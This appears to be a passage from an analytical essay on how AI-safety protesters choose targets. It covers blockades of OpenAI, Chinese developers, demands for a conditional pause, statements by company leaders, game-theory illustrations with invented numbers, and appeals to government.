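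These firms also have fewer employees who might take up the protesters' case. Few Meta employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI, and xAI was missing from it.

Leaders who have not admitted the danger are harder to embarrass, but this obstacle varies by company. Altman has admitted it, so protesters can quote him as easily as Amodei. xAI supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, and protesters could ask why it does not meet the standards it wanted the law to impose. Meta opposed that bill, so protesters may do better to criticize its political spending. Platformer reports that Meta planned to spend $65 million on the 2026 midterm elections to support pro-AI candidates, which would be the most it has ever spent on an election.

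In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing power at xAI's Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis, according to IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*. A campaign against that data centre could therefore hurt Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, as well as xAI, which has an F.

### Blockades, a jail sentence and a lockdown

Protesters at OpenAI have had more legal trouble than protesters anywhere else. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked its front door and sat in front of it. Police told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*. In mid-2026 a jury found one of them, Kaufmyn, guilty on four misdemeanour counts, though the judge dismissed one count over free speech concerns.

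Kaufmyn had argued that the danger from AI made the blockade necessary. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her, but the jury rejected her defence. Her 14-day sentence meant about seven days in jail from 14 August. The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She said Stop AI was already shifting its focus from companies to City Hall, because officials "need to stop those companies".

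Another such protest followed on 10 August, when police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

These cases are better evidence about tactics than about OpenAI. Police also arrested Stop AI members within hours of their blocking Anthropic's entrance in November 2026, while no arrests were reported when the crowd of 3 March chalked slogans outside OpenAI. A campaign that stays on the pavement has no legal reason to prefer Anthropic, but a group that blocks doors does, because a stay-away order can keep its most committed members from returning to a company they have already blocked.

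A threat of violence did more lasting damage. In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices because of threats from someone linked to Stop AI. Stop AI said the man had assaulted another member who stopped him from buying weapons, and that it feared he would attack OpenAI's staff. PauseAI US said it "does not work with StopAI" and had not done so since that group began, although Transformer notes that PauseAI co-organised a protest with the same man in 2024. Employees who fear an attack are unlikely to stop and talk to protesters at the door, so law-abiding groups have to distance themselves from Stop AI before they can reach OpenAI's staff.

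Cancelling a subscription avoids most of these problems. It requires no permit, frightens nobody, and reduces the company's revenue even if none of its employees sympathise with the protest. OpenAI is therefore most vulnerable through its hundreds of millions of users, but only to complaints that ordinary users share.

### Developers beyond the reach of a picket

Critics of every Western protest object that Chinese developers would carry on regardless. This is especially a problem for protesters who choose targets by conduct, because the Future of Life Institute graded DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai below Meta. A protest in London or San Francisco cannot reach these companies' managers, and a boycott would take away almost no users, since DeepSeek's app had only about 114,000 daily users in the United States in March 2026.

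How much protests against American companies help Chinese developers depends on the demand. A clause against domestic surveillance or a prompt safety report hardly slows a company down, so it gives Chinese developers little advantage, but a demand to slow down could give them a larger one. Suppose Chinese developers have a 10% chance of building extremely powerful AI first, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if they do, and American developers have the other 90%, with a 20% risk. The total risk of catastrophe is 21%. If protests slow the Americans enough to raise the Chinese chance to 15%, the total rises to 21.5%. But if the slower pace also cuts the American risk to 19%, the total falls to 20.65%, so the protests would have reduced the overall risk despite shrinking the American lead.

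Chinese state media have also rejected the American calls for restraint. According to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*, *China Daily* called them a reaction to growing competition from Beijing, because Amodei had written about slowing China's progress in his essay. Chinese journalists compared the proposed agreement to a club that writes its rules before drawing up the guest list, and said that no global safety system could be complete without China. The San Francisco marchers of July 2026 had already allowed for this by asking each company to stop only if China did too.

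## When should a protest address all the companies at once?

An AI company can answer any request to stop by saying that its rivals would carry on. The campaign group Stop the AI Race wrote its demand to address that objection. It wants the head of every major AI developer to promise publicly to stop building more powerful models if every other major developer in the world credibly does the same. No company would have to stop until all had agreed, so none would fall behind by stopping alone.

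The group marches past several offices because it wants this *conditional pause*. The promise takes effect only when the other companies have made it too, so winning it from one company isn't enough. Michaël Trazzi told the crowd in July 2026 that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). He wants companies everywhere, including in China, to stop training larger AI systems while people keep using today's. Researchers would work on narrower uses of AI and on safety instead, as Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported.

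The demand attracted at least one marcher whom a general protest against AI would have put off. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he came because the march had an objective companies could conceivably meet.

### Why a company might agree

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. The table uses invented numbers to show what one of two companies gains in each case.

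| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 2 | 4 |
| Company pauses | 0 | 3 |

Without an agreement, both companies race and get 2 each. A company that promises to pause only if its rival does avoids the risk of pausing alone and getting 0. If both make this promise, both pause and get 3 each. If either refuses, both still race and get 2 each, so neither loses by promising.

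A company that cheats by secretly continuing to train gets a payoff of 4 if nobody notices, but only 2 if its rival finds out and resumes training. With a 50% chance of discovery, its expected payoff is 3, the same as for keeping its word. The pause therefore holds only if outsiders are more likely than not to detect cheating, which is why the demand includes the word "credibly" and why companies keep raising verification.

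### What the leaders have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so," but added that it would be no use "unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). The blog also quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who thought this was easy for Hassabis to say because nobody expected all the others to agree soon.

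In July Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on the industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the testing worked, models would later have to pass it before deployment in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor reported that the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown if major risks emerged. A dangerous test result would trigger that slowdown, whereas the marchers want the trigger to be a promise by rivals.

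Anthropic's in-house institute set out the company's position in *When AI builds itself* on 4 June, writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" under two conditions. There would have to be systems for checking that developers worldwide had stopped and that nobody was using the pause to get ahead in secret. Other developers at or near the frontier would also have to slow down or stop in a way that outsiders could verify.

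The institute said a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, and warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It said one company could pause immediately but would achieve much less, because another would take the lead. Pigman, in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the industry had "a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Despite that headline, Anthropic had asked only for the option of a pause.

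By September, people inside the companies were more worried. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress but said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be valuable. He proposed three steps:

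- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei's condition for the rest was that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

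Sam Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. He said of the evaluators, "We will do the same," according to Alaska Native News' *'Hit the Brakes'*. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Altman had committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators, but Musk had made no commitment for xAI.

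### Expecting to pause and committing to pause

Trazzi told supporters before the July march that a chief executive who "expects" to pause has not committed to it. Anthropic's June text shows the difference. A company that only expects to pause can fail to do so without breaking its word. If it made a commitment, protesters could accuse it of a breach, as PauseAI did when Google was late with its safety report.

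Even a commitment might be worth little. Anthropic dropped its earlier general pledge to pause, and a company could safely make a conditional promise if it believed the condition would never be met. The marchers' wording makes this easier because it doesn't define which developers are "major", so a company could always name one more that had not agreed. A stronger promise would list the developers and specify what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide, the three questions Anthropic itself raised.

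Making the promise still has some value, because a government negotiating a treaty would know that the companies at home would not fight it. The promise would also show which leaders want a pause that includes everyone and which are using their rivals as an excuse.

Amodei's position on this became less clear on 30 November, when he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

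The first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out. The other two would count against even a pause that every developer joined, which is in some tension with the June text. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi took up a request from Scott Alexander and asked Amodei to say outright whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. Marchers could ask him the same question, and a yes or no would be more informative than another statement of concern.

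### Sympathetic companies and holdouts

A joint pause fails if one necessary company refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers must all commit and each decides independently. A sympathetic developer has a 0.5 chance of committing, another has 0.2 and a holdout has 0.05. The chance that all three commit is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.005. The table shows how this changes if a protest adds 0.1 to one developer's chance.

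| Developer that protesters push | Its chance before | Its chance after | Chance that all three commit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| Holdout | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

A protest that raises a stubborn holdout's chance of agreeing by only one percentage point does as much good as one that raises the sympathetic developer's chance by ten.

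People who would start with the sympathetic company can object that companies influence each other's decisions. Suppose the sympathetic company has a 0.5 chance of committing, its commitment would raise the middle company's chance to 0.4, and the holdout's chance would rise to 0.6 once both had committed. The chance that all three commit is then 0.12. Adding 0.1 to the sympathetic company's chance raises this to 0.144, while adding 0.1 to the holdout's raises it to 0.14, so the sympathetic company is now the slightly better target.

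The best order of targets depends on how the holdout would react to the other companies' promises. In this example, protesters should start with the sympathetic company only if those promises would make the holdout more likely to commit than the sympathetic company is now. If they raised the holdout's chance of committing from 0.05 to only 0.3, the holdout would still be the better first target.

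Altman's quick agreement to admit evaluators is some evidence that one commitment leads to another. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than pausing, and thezvi reported in December that companies had not given evaluators the full access they had promised. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has shown little sign of following. He called tightly controlling AI "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

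A conditional pause avoids one problem with targeting companies one at a time. No company stops until all have agreed, so a company can't win customers by refusing.

A company may still refuse a joint pause because it is behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a pause would keep those two in front. Some critics suspect that this is why large AI companies sign safety letters. A trailing company such as Meta or xAI therefore has more reason to refuse than the leaders do, and protesters who want a joint pause have to change its mind.

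The marches have not put most of their effort there. The March and July marches both skipped Meta, whose headquarters are outside San Francisco, and the July march also skipped xAI. Visiting the nearest offices makes sense for a march on foot, but by the arithmetic above, this approach would need a strong chain reaction among the companies to work.

### Why protesters turned to government

A law does not need every company's consent. If a law binding all three developers in the example had a 2% chance of passing, it would be four times as likely as all three committing voluntarily.

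The companies have their own reasons to want government involved. Fortune reported that they wanted neutral guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They may also be unable to agree on a pause by themselves, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested.

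Others object to leaving the decision to the companies at all. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. Congressman Ro Khanna said that Amodei's September plan "doesn't go nearly far enough" and called for a ban on self-improving AI, along with civil and criminal liability for AI companies (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

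Stop the AI Race turned to government days later. On 17 September, its marchers took their demand for an AI emergency and a local pause to San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, and the city's Board of Supervisors, Mediafax reported. The day before, Max Blair, one of the organisers, had welcomed the pressure from politicians and chief executives but said the campaign needed "a groundswell of public support", according to Torrez. Trazzi also invited employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to join the appeal, which gave them an option other than quitting.

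A city emergency in San Francisco makes some sense as a demand because two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have their headquarters there. But it is doubtful that city officials could enforce a pause, and even if they could, Google DeepMind in London and the Chinese developers could carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic might also move the work elsewhere, as Hoechst did when German protesters made biotechnology harder at home. A city emergency would therefore be closer to forcing two companies to stop alone than to a conditional pause. It might still be worthwhile if it led the state or federal government to act.

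On 14 November about 150 people rallied outside OpenAI and demanded a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen the following Thursday. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* (2026), a Greek version of an AFP report, quotes Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, as saying that OpenAI would gain if Anthropic alone slowed down, and China would gain if the United States alone did. The protesters' demand was meant for the two presidents, since OpenAI could not have signed the treaty.

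Governments can refuse a slowdown too. Trump rejected one in September, as Alberto recounts, and Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's call for one. If protesters directed their demand at governments, they would have to persuade two reluctant states instead of several reluctant chief executives, though voters would also have a way to apply pressure.

The 19 November rally demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic could have met part of that demand by no longer using its models to build their successors, but the crowd wanted the authorities to act. Africanews' *Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO* says the demands centred on strict regulation and public accountability, and that Anthropic would face tougher scrutiny from a Democratic-led Congress the next year.

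Eleven days later Amodei proposed a speed limit instead of a ban. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days and delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The rally may have added some pressure, but in September Amodei had already named self-improvement as one of his two main concerns.

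The company's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors will punish every act of caution.

According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Congressman Greg Casar responded to the CEO's call by saying that slowing down was not enough. He pointed to a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed to ban superintelligence permanently. Protesters who want a ban could ask legislators to support that bill.

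### What a protest loses by visiting everyone

A march past several companies is harder to report accurately than an accusation against one. The July march had one conditional demand, but Financial Express also described protesters calling for limits on all new model training, and its headline linked the march to layoffs. Hindustan Times described a demand for regulation and a halt to progress. Marchers carried signs about low-quality AI content and profits as well as the AI race, so reporters had several stories to choose from.

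No single company has to answer, either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone target loses 9 points to bad publicity if it stays silent and 5 if it answers, so it is better off answering. If three companies share the same bad publicity, each loses only 3 by staying silent, and none has a reason to reply. This fits what happened fairly well. After PauseAI singled out Google, the company eventually explained who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Financial Express reported that companies had not directly responded to the marchers.

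Organisers could reduce this drawback by putting the same yes-or-no question to each chief executive by name and publishing the replies. If one clearly answered yes, the others' silence would be easier to notice.

### Which target suits which demand

The right target depends on who can grant the demand and on whether a company would lose ground to its rivals by agreeing.

| Demand | Who can grant it | Whom to press | Reason |
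|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a promise | The company that made it | That company alone | It can fix the breach without its rivals |
| Accept outside testing | Each company separately | One likely to agree, then its rivals in turn | Agreement costs little and others may copy it |
| Halt alone | One company | The company with the clearest lead, if any | Others would take its customers and perhaps its lead |
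| Halt together | Every major developer, or governments | All of them, with most effort at the holdout | One refusal blocks the pause |
| Support a law | Companies can back it, but legislators must pass it | Legislators, and companies that lobby against it | The law would bind everyone |
| Declare an emergency | City, state or national officials | Those officials | A company cannot declare one |

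It is hardest to choose a target for a demand that one company halt alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the companies' staff letter that "They could just stop", according to The Next Web. Supporters of a unilateral pause can also argue that a short one, perhaps three months and open to outside checks, would put pressure on other leaders who have said they might stop if their rivals did. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small step in that direction. But Anthropic has promised to hold back on its own only when it has a clear lead. Protesters who want more would be asking for something that it says would only change who is in front.

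A demand that companies support a law needs to name a bill or a specific rule, because the heads of the leading companies can easily agree that government should do something. Asking Anthropic for a speed limit on self-improvement would achieve little now that Amodei has proposed one. Protesters could ask Anthropic why it waits 14 days when it wants the law to require at least 60. They could ask OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI whether those companies would support the 60-day minimum.
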